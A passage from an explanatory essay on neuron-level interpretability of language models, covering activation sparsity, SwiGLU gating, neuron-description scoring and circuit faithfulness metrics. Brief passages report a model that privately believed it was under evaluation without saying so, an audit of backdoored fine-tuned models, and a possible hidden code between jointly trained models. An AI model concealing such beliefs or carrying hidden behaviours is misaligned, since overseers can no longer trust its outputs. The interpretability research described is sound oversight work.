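In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has about 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed on each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

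| Family | Sizes | Neurons kept per token | Rise in neurons kept | Rise in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times | 100 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times | 23 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times | 7 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times | 4 times |

The number also rose between two mixture-of-experts models in the Granite family, though mostly because the larger one has more layers.

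The number of neurons the model needs matters more than their share of the total to anyone who wants to read an explanation. If each neuron's description took 15 words, the descriptions for one token in the largest Gemma 3 model would total 4.3 million words, without explaining how the neurons combine. To claim that such a model is fully interpretable, researchers would need a way to group neurons or leave most of them out.

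The 286,000 neurons have to support everything the model predicts about the next token, including grammar, spelling and punctuation. Explaining one particular behaviour should take far fewer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built circuits from neurons to explain particular behaviours in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

Part of the increase may also come from how inneratom-ai set the budget. Larger models have lower losses, so 2.9 per cent is a smaller absolute amount for them. If a small model has a loss of 3.5 and a large one 2.2, the small model's loss may rise by 0.10 and the large one's by only 0.06. Bushnaq's point that the same rise does more harm at a low loss is a reason to be stricter with large models. But repeating the study with the same absolute budget for every model would show how much of the increase is due to this choice.

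The title *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* overstates the study's results. Cammarata claimed that most neuron poles have one main job, and a model could use 286,000 neurons on a token even if each had a single clear job. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90 per cent figure separately by labelling neurons. The post asked Goodfire's researchers to point out mistakes, but nobody had commented a day after it appeared.

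### What the router contributes

inneratom-ai found another reason to be careful about results from mixture-of-experts models. Neurons in experts look unusually selective, in that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. But this is true only if one measures them on the tokens that the router sends to their expert.

If an expert receives only place names, one of its neurons might respond strongly to "Paris" but be capable of responding just as strongly to semicolons. The neuron would appear to detect only "Paris" because the router never sends semicolons to that expert.

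To measure this effect in two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard method for clustering similar items, instead of using the router's groups. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity in these two models came from sorting the tokens.

The label "Paris" would still be accurate for the neuron in the example, since it never receives a semicolon in normal use. But a full explanation would also have to cover how the router chooses experts, and neurons in a dense model might not be as clean. inneratom-ai had not yet run the check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, so the router may contribute less.

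### What a small average can hide

All these results use loss averaged over a body of text, and an average can stay low even if the deletion has destroyed something important. In the XOR network, for example, keeping only the stronger neuron for each pair of inputs has the same effect as ablating h2, so the output changes only when both inputs are on, from 0 to 2.

The squared error on that input is 4. If all four inputs are equally common, the average loss is 1, and the problem is obvious. If both inputs are on in only 1 per cent of the data, the average loss is 0.04. If the other three inputs are equally common, the lowest possible loss for a network that always gives the same answer is about 0.22. With 0.22 as the baseline, the damaged network would score 82 per cent on the loss-recovered scale from the previous section. But it no longer computes XOR, because it fails on the only input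 that distinguishes XOR from OR.

The same thing can happen in a language model. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2, so a 2.9 per cent rise is 0.058. If the loss rises equally on every token, a correct token's probability might fall from 50 per cent to 47 per cent, which hardly matters. If the whole rise falls on 1 per cent of tokens, the loss on those tokens rises by 5.8, and a correct token's probability might fall from 90 per cent to 0.3 per cent. The model has effectively lost the ability to predict those tokens, but the average loss is the same in both cases.

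Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax*, found a real example of weak activations that models need. They studied models with smooth activation functions, which, unlike ReLU, let slightly negative inputs through as small negative activations. They chose a small group of neurons whose inputs were distributed very differently from a bell curve, and zeroed only the negative inputs to those neurons' activation functions. The models became much worse at grammar tests.

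As a control, Kong and colleagues did the same to many more of the other neurons, choosing the number so that perplexity rose by the same amount. This second deletion left grammar largely unharmed, but the models did worse on other kinds of tests than after the first. They traced the extra loss from the first deletion mainly to the words that hold a sentence's grammar together. The two deletions raised average loss equally but removed different abilities, so separate tests were needed to identify which abilities each had removed.

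The choice of text matters for the same reason. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which prompts and documents Goodfire's results were based on. The post argued that interpretability is most valuable when a model does something unexpected, so an explanation should work on unusual inputs as well as familiar ones. It suggested testing explanations on prompts with new patterns that the model must learn on the spot, nonsense text, odd tokens that make models misbehave, system prompts, and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training.

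Jailbreaks are so rare in ordinary text that deleting weak activations could change the model's response to all of them without visibly raising the average loss. Anyone using the remaining 7.8 per cent of activations to explain why a jailbreak works needs to check that the jailbreak still works after the deletion.

### How a SwiGLU neuron can matter while its activation is weak

Qwen models use a kind of gated neuron called SwiGLU. One of its two weighted sums, g, is the gate, and the other, s, is what this section will call the signal. The activation is:

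activation = Swish(g) × s, where Swish(g) = g / (1 + e^−g)

The neuron then multiplies its output vector by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so a negative activation subtracts a multiple of the output vector.

Swish is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is large and negative. In between it dips slightly below zero, to a minimum of about −0.28 when g is −1.28. A gate that is a little below zero therefore lets some of the signal through and reverses its sign. The four combinations of signs look like this:

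| Gate (g) | Signal (s) | Swish(g) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.73 | 2.19 |
| 1 | −3 | 0.73 | −2.19 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.27 | −0.81 |
| −1 | −3 | −0.27 | 0.81 |

The last row shows a double-negative activation, which is positive because it is the product of two negative numbers but weak because the gate is nearly closed. With gates of 3 and −3, the strong activations grow to 8.6 in size and the weak ones shrink to 0.43. Deleting activations from weakest to strongest will therefore tend to remove those in the last two rows first.

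Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give an example of how this changes a neuron's effect. Suppose the gate weights, signal weights and output vector all point towards the word "review". If the model already leans towards "review", the gate and signal values are both positive, and the neuron reinforces that prediction. If the model leans slightly against "review", both values are negative, so the activation is still positive and the neuron pushes towards "review", against the model's prediction.

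The activation is positive in both cases, so an audit that splits each neuron into a positive and a negative pole can still put two different jobs under one label. If the auditor looks only at the strongest positive activations, the double-negative job will not appear.

Gerstner and Schütze (2026) found a neuron like this in the last layer of the language model OLMo-7B using *GLUScope*, a tool that shows examples for each of the four combinations. The neuron's output vector makes the word "again" more likely. When the gate is open and the signal is positive, its activation reaches 3.48, but the examples have no obvious pattern. In 67.7 per cent of cases, the gate is open and the signal is negative. The activation then goes as low as −5.12, usually before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "later". The activations are clearly connected with "again" only when the gate and signal are both negative.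 The strongest of these often occur where "again" is a likely next word, as after "once".

These activations make up 17 per cent of the total and never exceed 1.58. Since Swish is never below −0.28 when the gate is negative, an activation of 1.58 requires a signal of about −5.6 or lower. The neuron was therefore receiving a strong signal while its gate was nearly closed. This shows that a neuron's most meaningful activations can be much weaker than its largest ones. Whether the keep-the-strongest test would delete this activation depends on how strong the other neurons in the layer are on the same token.

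### Reasoning and double-negative activations

Tigges and colleagues titled part of their paper "Restoring reasoning with double-negative activations". The title implies that deleting weak activations damaged the model's reasoning, even though the average loss rose by only 2.9 per cent, and that putting double-negative activations back repaired at least some of the damage. If so, activation strength is a poor guide to which neurons matter for reasoning.

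At least two explanations are possible. Double-negative activations might play a particular role in reasoning, or reasoning might depend on the combined effect of many weak activations of any kind. Each layer has 3,776 deleted activations. If each has a strength of 0.1 and a tenth of its output vector lies along some shared direction, together they move the residual stream by about 38 in that direction. That is about as much as a dozen neurons with activations of 3 and output vectors pointing exactly that way. Restoring the same number of other weak activations, with the same strengths, would help distinguish these explanations. If reasoning recovered just as well, the signs would not matter.

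Other evidence suggests that an activation's sign may matter. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) reports that neurons distinguished correct from incorrect reasoning especially well when their average activation was positive for one and negative for the other. A neuron with averages of 0.1 and −0.1 would meet this condition, but the keep-the-strongest test would probably delete it in both cases. However, such a neuron may only be responding to the difference between correct and incorrect reasoning, so this evidence doesn't show that the model needs it.

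The written descriptions that Tigges and colleagues produced for neurons were more precise for strong activations than for weak ones. If reasoning depends on weak activations, the descriptions are least reliable for the activations a reader would need to understand that reasoning.

Average loss is particularly misleading for reasoning because researchers measure it on existing text, where the model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens, even if it predicted some of them wrongly. When the model writes its own solution, it has to continue from its mistakes.

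Small errors build up over many steps. Suppose a problem takes 200 steps and one wrong step spoils the answer. If the intact model gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time, it solves the problem 82 per cent of the time. If deletion lowers per-step accuracy to 99 per cent, it solves the problem only 13 per cent of the time. The loss on each step rises by 0.009, less than a sixth of the 0.058 in the earlier example. Models can sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, so the real drop may be smaller, but deletion could also damage their ability to notice them. To measure the real drop, researchers need to let the model write complete solutions after the deletion, score the final answers, and report results for short and long problems separately.

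## Predicting a neuron's behaviour from a written description

Deleting weak activations shows roughly how many neurons a model needs on a token, but not what any of them does. To find that out, researchers write a description of a neuron and test whether it predicts the neuron's activations:

1. Run the model on a large body of text and collect the passages where the neuron is most active.
2. Show some of them to a person or a language model, with the activation marked on each token, and ask for a short description.
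3. Give the description to a judge, who may also be a person or a model, along with new passages that have no activations marked.
4. Ask the judge to predict the activations, and compare the predictions with the real ones.

The last step exposes descriptions that sound right but don't predict the neuron's activity. For example, "abstract ideas" won't help a judge predict which tokens in a new passage will activate the neuron, even if it seems a fair summary of twenty earlier ones.

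### Simulation scores in 2023

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated the whole procedure in 2023, using GPT-4 to write the descriptions. The judge simulated the neuron by reading the description and guessing an activation for every token in a text. According to the research group EleutherAI, the score was the correlation between the guessed and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

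This project found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. But a low score could mean that the neuron has no simple description, that the describer missed one, or that the judge applied a good description badly. Cammarata now gets very different results, which he attributes to better tools and newer models.

The correlation can also overstate how accurate the judge's predictions are. EleutherAI gives the example of a judge who marks the word "stop" wherever it occurs, although the neuron responds to it only in some contexts. If "stop" occurs ten times in a text of 1,000 tokens and the neuron fires equally strongly on five of them, the correlation is 0.71, even though half of the marked tokens are wrong. Correlation is also unaffected by scale. A judge who guesses 1 whenever the real activation is 10, and 0 whenever it is 0, gets a perfect correlation,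 but replacing the neuron's activations with those guesses would give the model only a tenth of the neuron's normal contribution.

EleutherAI also tried a simpler test called detection, in which the judge only says whether a whole passage contains the feature. Smaller and faster models can do this reliably, so researchers can test each description on much more text. But EleutherAI acknowledges that detection is easier than simulation. A good score doesn't show that the judge can predict which token activates the neuron or how strongly.

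### Goodfire's three tests

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write descriptions of them. The researchers then tested the descriptions in three ways.

In the first test, detection, a judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was 95 per cent accurate when the comparison passages were random text. If half the passages were random, guessing would be 50 per cent accurate.

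The second was simulation, with a better measure than correlation. Ablating a neuron damages the model's predictions, so the researchers measured how much of the damage the simulated activations could undo. The simulated activations undid 73 per cent of the damage that could be undone. Activations simulated at a tenth of their true size would do badly on this test, even though they could correlate perfectly with the real ones.

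The 73 per cent is a share of the most that any simulation could recover, rather than of all the damage. Suppose ablating a neuron raises the loss on some passages by 0.10, and the best possible simulation would undo 0.08 of that. A score of 73 per cent then means that the simulation undid 0.058, or 58 per cent of the damage. The result also applies only where the neuron's activations are strong. A useful comparison would be a cruder simulation that marks the same tokens but gives them all the same activation. If that recovered 65 per cent, the descriptions would predict well where a neuron fires but add little about how strongly.

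In the third test, a model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A neuron that fires on one token in 10,000 fires about a million times in such a corpus, and the new text has to produce a stronger activation than all of them. That would be hard with a description unrelated to what activates the neuron.

But the test needs only one text that activates the neuron at the top of its range. A description of Cammarata's Titanic neuron could pass without mentioning the other voyages and steam engines that activate it weakly. A writer who can measure the neuron's response may also find such a text by trial and error. To see how much the description helps, one could give a second writer the same number of attempts and a few strongly activating passages, but no description.

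### Why random text is an easy contrast

Even a vague description can distinguish text that activates a neuron from random text, because random text is usually about a different subject. Suppose a neuron activates on passages about the Titanic but not on passages about other ships, and a judge given only the description "ships" must predict which of 200 passages activate it. If 100 are about the Titanic and 100 are random, including one that mentions a ferry, the judge gets 199 right. If the random passages are replaced with 100 about other ships, the judge gets only 100 right, which is no better than guessing.

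There is also a problem with base rates. Precision is the share of a judge's positive predictions that are correct. It depends on the hit rate h (the share of real firings the judge predicts), the false-alarm rate f (the share of other cases where the judge wrongly predicts a firing), and the share r of all cases in which the neuron fires:

precision = h·r / (h·r + f·(1 − r))

If a neuron fires on 1 token in 10,000, it fires 100 times in a million tokens. A judge with a hit rate of 95 per cent predicts 95 of these firings. If its false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, it also wrongly predicts firing on 49,995 of the other 999,900 tokens. Only 95 of its 50,090 positive predictions are correct, so its precision is 0.19 per cent.

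Goodfire's judge predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage, which is a more forgiving test. If passages are 100 tokens long and none contains more than one firing, the neuron fires in 1 passage in 100, and the precision is 16 per cent.

The 95 per cent accuracy doesn't tell us how the errors were divided between misses and false alarms, and this matters a great deal. In a test with equal numbers of both kinds of passage, every row below gives 95 per cent accuracy:

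| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision if the neuron fires in 1 case in 10,000 | Precision if it fires in 1 case in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 90.1% | 0.1% | 8% | 90% |
| 95% | 5% | 0.19% | 16% |
| 100% | 10% | 0.10% | 9% |

A small test can't distinguish the first two rows. If a judge raises no false alarms on 100 random passages, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. For predictions about single tokens to be right even half the time, the judge's false-alarm rate for this neuron would have to be below about 1 in 10,000.

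How much this matters depends on what the description is for. Anyone with access to the model can measure the neuron directly, so they don't need to predict it. A researcher who wants to know why the neuron just fired mainly needs the hit rate, which is how often the description fits when the neuron fires and doesn't depend on how rare the firings are. A description with low precision also fits a lot of text that leaves the neuron inactive, so it is too broad to define what the neuron detects. For example, "ships" fits every passage that activates the Titanic neuron, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know whether the model treats the Titanic differently from other ships.

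### Counting a neuron's uses

A good description has to cover all of a neuron's important uses, so Tigges and colleagues needed a way to count them. They traced the small circuit around the neuron in different contexts to see which earlier neurons drove its activation and how its output affected later neurons, then clustered similar circuits into "modes". They relied on circuits more than on the topics of the passages because texts that seem unrelated may activate a neuron for the same reason. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode with far more causal effect than the rest.

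One of their examples is a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. If tornadoes accounted for 2 per cent of its strong firings, a judge given only the word "Colorado" could still predict the other 98 per cent and do very well on detection. That description would be good enough to summarise the neuron, but not to explain the model's answer to a question about a tornado in Kansas.

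The number of modes depends on how similar two circuits must be to count as one. The same neuron makes "John" more likely for both John the Ripper and John's Gospel, but different earlier neurons presumably drive it in each case. A method that gives a lot of weight to the causes of a firing might therefore find two modes, while a method that looks at the effect would find one.

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that much of the disagreement about neurons with "one meaning" comes from mixing up different criteria. Researchers may require a neuron to fire on a coherent set of inputs, to detect a concept reliably, to have a short description, to play a single causal role, or to have no smaller components. A neuron can meet one criterion and fail another. For example, the John neuron doesn't fire on a coherent set of inputs, but it arguably plays a single causal role.

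Another reason to be careful with descriptions is that every direction in activation space has some text that activates it most, and a capable describer can often find something those passages have in common. Researchers can check for this by repeating the analysis on random directions, which mix many neurons in arbitrary proportions. Tigges and colleagues included random-direction baselines in their study of modes. If random directions also had a few tidy modes, the tidiness would probably come from the method. If random directions were much messier, neurons would be better units than arbitrary mixtures.

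Neurons could outperform arbitrary mixtures of neurons and still not be the best units available. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the neurons of the image classifier AlexNet with principal components, which are the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. Explanations based on the components reflected the network's function more completely and were easier to understand. AlexNet is old, and Cammarata found that newer architectural features made InceptionV1's neurons much more legible, so the result may not hold for current language models. Comparing neurons with principal components is still a stricter test than comparing them with random directions.

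### What a neuron adds to the output

The usual description covers only when a neuron fires. Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's Fellows programme, also interpreted each neuron's output vector, using a tool called the J-lens. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

An existing automated description of when the John neuron activates did not mention John. A judge might have used it to predict the neuron's activations quite well without learning what the neuron does. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so in practice the neuron subtracts its output vector from the residual stream. A label for the vector alone would describe the opposite of the neuron's effect.

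They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the sampled cases, which is good evidence that outputs are easier to describe than inputs. But several of the models inneratom-ai tested needed more than 100,000 neurons per token to stay within the loss budget. If the 1 per cent rate applied to them, more than 1,000 neurons would be adding two unrelated concepts on each token. Whether that matters depends on how much those neurons affect the prediction.

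Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so one description should usually be enough. If a vector meant one thing in layer 10 and another in layer 20, researchers would need to describe the neuron's output separately for every later layer that uses it.

### Different text, different description

Describers see only passages from the researchers' corpus. A neuron might respond to numbered steps of any kind, with an activation of 9 for recipes and 8 for contracts. If the corpus were full of recipes, the twenty strongest passages would all be recipes, and the describer would probably write "cooking instructions". If it contained legal documents instead, the describer would write "contract clauses". Either description could do well on new passages from its own corpus, so the mistake would appear only when someone tested the description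 on the other corpus.

In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron in BERT, an early language model, could appear to represent a single simple concept in one dataset and a different one in another. They called this an "interpretability illusion". Shone and Dunlap list it among the findings that led researchers away from interpreting individual neurons.

Descriptions based on a neuron's strongest activations can also miss part of what it does. In the OLMo neuron that makes "again" more likely, the activations most clearly connected with that word were fairly weak, so a describer who saw only the passages with the strongest activations would have missed the connection. Goodfire responds that strong activations have most of the influence, and Cammarata adds that examining weaker ones tends to reveal related uses rather than make a neuron illegible. This is a reasonable defence for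 typical neurons on ordinary text, but it doesn't cover behaviours that depend on weak activations, as reasoning may.

In one of the tests on unusual text in the post by testingthewaters, the tester invents a random system with hidden states, shows the model a series of observations from it, and asks for the next one. The model can't have memorised the answer, so a useful explanation would have to cover how the model learns the pattern from the prompt.

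The post also proposes a simple baseline, which is how much we learn from reading the prompt alone. Many accurate descriptions would not improve on it. If a passage is about the Titanic, learning that the Titanic neuron is active adds almost nothing. One could run the comparison by asking two groups to predict a model's answers, giving one group only the prompts and the other the prompts and descriptions of the active neurons. The difference in their accuracy would measure what the descriptions add.

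Some descriptions of a model's internal state seem to go beyond the prompt. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) described whole activation vectors from the residual stream instead of single neurons. They trained one language model to turn a vector into text and another to rebuild the vector from that text alone. A description scores higher the closer the rebuilt vector is to the original. When they used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

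Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the text is true. The two models train together, so they could in principle develop a code in which odd word choices carry information that a human reader would miss or misunderstand. The training doesn't explicitly reward explanations for being readable or faithful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations still became more informative during training, and checked the audit findings with independent methods.

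### From described neurons to an understood network

Even perfect descriptions of every neuron would leave out how the neurons work together. The XOR, OR and AND networks have identical hidden neurons, so their neuron descriptions would be identical, as would any detection or simulation scores based on activations. A test of whether someone understands the network would have to cover combinations of neurons. For example, researchers could give a person the descriptions of all the neurons active on a prompt and ask them to predict the model's output, then ask how ablating two particular neurons together would change it.

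Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* why it is difficult to fill the gap by reading the connections between neurons from the weights, even when every unit has a clear meaning. Units pass information through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are units, so their directions have to overlap. For example, a "Paris" unit might write along the direction (1, 0) while a unit for semicolons reads along (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of these vectors gives a connection of 0.6, which looks as if the model uses "Paris" to detect semicolons. But the overlap may result only from the limited number of dimensions, and if the two units are never active together, the connection never has any effect.

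Turner and colleagues call a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens, which suggested but did not prove that they were interference. To study the problem more directly, the team trained a one-layer transformer and scored each connection by how much it changed the outputs and whether it helped. A list of descriptions and a complete list of weights are therefore not enough to identify a model's circuits, because researchers also need to know which connections matter on real text.

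The effects of two units may also not add up as their descriptions suggest. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) reports experiments with steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered a model towards a different task, but adding both steered it towards a third, unrelated task. He also trained a single vector that produced four different tasks at four strengths. Accurate descriptions of the first two vectors on their own, or of the last one at a single strength, could therefore lead to completely wrong predictions about the combined vectors or the other strengths.

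This matters for neurons because each one also adds a fixed vector at varying strengths. But Hewitt trained his vectors to behave this way, so his results show what a language model can do with a vector, not how often a typical neuron causes such surprises. They are a good reason to test descriptions at several strengths and in combination.

Another approach is to find groups of neurons first and then explain each group as a unit. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searches for groups that recur across prompts, without deciding in advance what they should do. A group is necessary if ablating it substantially changes the prediction, and sufficient if ablating all the other MLP neurons in the same layers leaves the prediction mostly intact. In one case, six neurons and four others that are always on largely preserved the prediction.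 The median KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, was 0.053, which is about the difference between a 50:50 prediction and a 66:34 one.

Many prompts remained unexplained. The search may have missed the right groups, or the model may have used too many neurons for any small group to be sufficient. In the second case, the descriptions of single neurons could all be accurate but too numerous to use.

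### What Goodfire and the Anthropic Fellows can say in reply

Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Their main claim is that a neuron's important firings have a small number of functions that a short description can capture. As well as labelling neurons, they base their modes on circuits and worked through two cases in which a model resolves a neuron's different meanings. Someone who objects that neurons interact is asking for more of this work, which readable neurons make easier.

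Most of the objections also apply to other units. Sparse autoencoder features need descriptions too, which can be too broad or depend on the dataset, and the connections between features can be interference. The autoencoder also leaves part of the activations unexplained. If Arora and colleagues are right that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, it is reasonable to start with neurons and avoid this reconstruction error.

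There is also some evidence that imperfect descriptions are useful. In their second study, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using their strongest passages, their automated descriptions and the J-lens. They used a Claude agent for some of the selection and a simple similarity search for the rest. The chosen neurons matched trained steering methods with no further training or labelled examples. They were weaker as detectors, which is consistent with the problem with false alarms.

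Shone and Dunlap also studied models that had acquired hidden or unwanted behaviours through further training, such as a backdoor, which makes a model behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger. They compared each neuron in the altered model with the same neuron in the original. The altered models reused functions that the neurons already had, so knowing what a neuron did in the original helped an auditor work out what the further training had added.

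An auditor who uses descriptions only as leads can tolerate some bad ones. The auditor can test each description by ablating the neuron or trying new prompts, so a wrong one wastes time but need not lead to a wrong conclusion. Bad descriptions are a bigger problem for a company that wants to show that its model has no hidden behaviour, because if a neuron's description looks harmless but leaves out a rare use, nobody has a reason to check that neuron.

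## Replacing parts of the network with the explanation

An explanation of how neurons work together implies predictions about what will happen if someone changes a value inside the network, so researchers can test it by making the change. Ordinary inputs aren't enough, as the XOR network shows, because two different explanations fit all four of them:

- Explanation A: h1 is OR, which is 1 if at least one input is on. h2 is AND, which is 1 if both are on. The output is OR minus AND.
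- Explanation B: h1 is the sum s, the number of inputs that are on. h2 is the excess c, the number on beyond the first. The output is s − 2c.

A and B both give 0, 1, 1, 0, but when both inputs are on, h1 is 1 according to A and 2 according to B. In a network this small, we can look at h1 and see that it is 2. In a language model, however, the difference between an activation of 1 and 2 might not affect later layers, and we can't find out whether it does by recording the activations.

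### Activation patching

The simplest intervention, activation patching, starts with one part of the network and two similar inputs that should produce different outputs. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, call these the clean and the corrupted input. The researcher runs the network on both, copies the part's activation from one run into the other, and measures how far the output moves. If the copy goes from the clean run into the corrupted one, the usual score is the share of the clean behaviour that comes back:

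recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

In the XOR network, suppose the clean input is (0,1), which gives an output of 1, and the corrupted input is (1,1), which gives an output of 0. Copying h2 from the clean run into the corrupted run gives an output of 2 − 0 = 2, a recovery of 200 per cent. Copying h1 instead gives 1 − 2 = −1, a recovery of −100 per cent. Only copying both gives exactly 100 per cent. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) limits recovery to between 0 and 100 per cent, which is convenient for statistics. With that limit, h2 would score 100 per cent here and h1 would score 0, so h2 would look like the whole mechanism and h1 would look irrelevant.

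A high recovery shows that the part carries information that differs between the two inputs and that the output depends on this information, but not what the information is. For example, explanations A and B both predict that h2 matters, so a high recovery for h2 doesn't distinguish between them.

Patching also misses anything that is the same in both inputs. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that must remember whether a variable in a Python program holds a set or a string. The two inputs in each pair use the same variable name, so patching misses the part of the model that copies the name to where the model uses it.

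Exact patching requires a separate run for every part, so a model with half a million neurons needs half a million runs for each pair of inputs. Researchers often estimate each part's effect instead, by multiplying the change in its activation by the output's sensitivity to that activation. This lets them score all the parts together. They can then check the highest-scoring parts by actually patching them.

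### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A claim about a circuit goes further than a claim about one part, because it says that a particular set of parts carries out the behaviour. To test it, researchers need the circuit, a set of inputs, a replacement value for whatever they ablate, and a score m for the behaviour. For example, m might be how strongly the model prefers the right verb to the wrong one. Arora and colleagues use these formulas:

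faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

completeness = (m(everything else) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

"Circuit only" means that every part outside the circuit stays at its average activation, and "nothing" means that every part of the model does. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is 0, despite the name, because the rest of the model should be unable to do the task without the circuit.

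Minimality means that the circuit has no unnecessary parts. Removing parts one at a time isn't enough to check this, because if two attention heads do the same job, removing either one may change nothing. Wang and colleagues dealt with this in *Interpretability in the Wild* by looking for other parts to remove first. As *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes the test, a head counts as necessary if removing it makes a large difference once some other set of heads is gone. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses "minimality" for something simpler, the share of the model's connections that the circuit contains.

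A circuit that passes all three tests is sufficient for the measured behaviour, can't be replaced by the rest of the model, and has no unnecessary parts. But this holds only for the chosen score. In the XOR network, suppose m is the average output when exactly one input is on, minus the average output otherwise. The whole network scores 1, and with both neurons held at their averages it scores 0. With only h1 held at its average, the outputs are 1, 1, 1, −1, and m is still 1. With only h2 held at its average, m is 0.

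So h2 alone is a circuit with a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, and it can't be made smaller. But it gets two of the four inputs wrong. One output is too high by 1 and the other is too low by 1, so the errors cancel in the average.

### How the ablation method changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found the same problem in what they call the most studied circuit in any language model. Wang and colleagues had identified this circuit by hand in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The circuit completes sentences such as "After Ann and Tom arrived, Tom gave the keys to", where the right answer is Ann, the name that has appeared only once. This task is called indirect object identification (IOI), and the score is how much the model prefers the right name to the wrong one.

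The original test gave the circuit a faithfulness of 87 per cent. Miller and his co-authors kept the circuit and changed the test:

- Ablating connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. With the circuit's own token positions, the typical score was well over 100 per cent.
- Replacing activations with values from another input, instead of averages, gave lower scores.
- Ablating heads at every token, instead of only at the tokens outside the circuit's description, also gave lower scores.
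- Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gave higher scores than averaging first.

Some combinations gave the circuit a score below zero. Scores also varied widely between sentences, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences, so Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

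Some of these tests may be better than others for a given circuit. Miller and colleagues agree, for instance, that a circuit specified as a list of connections should be tested by ablating connections. But they show that there is often no single correct replacement value, using a tiny transformer that programmers wrote by hand, so its algorithm is known. One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Copying in the value from another input changes nothing, so by that test the connection isn't part of the circuit, but setting the value to zero destroys the position information, so by that test it is. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out the position counts as part of the task.

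The replacement value also affects the search for backup heads, which take over when other heads stop working. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that when heads in GPT-2 small were ranked by the effect of ablating each one alone, the ranking identified the backups with an AUC of 0.603 when the replacement was zero and 0.753 when it was the average (guessing would score 0.5). A ranking designed to detect backups depended much less on the replacement value, scoring between 0.941 and 0.974 with all four values tested.

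### Two hundred neurons and a hundred thousand connections

Arora and colleagues built circuits from single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, counting the same neuron at two different tokens as two. The model has about 459,000 neurons, so this is a small fraction of them.

It is also far below the 100,000 or more neurons per token that inneratom-ai found several models needed for ordinary text, but the two figures measure different things. Arora and colleagues tested only the choice between two forms of a verb, in sentences built from four templates. They also held the other neurons at their average values, which preserves whatever those neurons contribute on every sentence.

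A mechanism includes the connections between neurons as well as the neurons themselves. When Arora and colleagues also selected the connections, starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80 per cent faithfulness. A person could read 200 neuron descriptions in an afternoon but couldn't get through 100,000 connections in that time.

They got closer to a readable mechanism on questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method found 257 neurons for that question, and they picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. They then multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor, and for five of the six groups this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's description. Suppressing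 the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. This is better evidence than a faithfulness score because it tests what the neurons represent as well as whether they matter, but it is weaker for the researchers having selected the neurons and the factors by hand.

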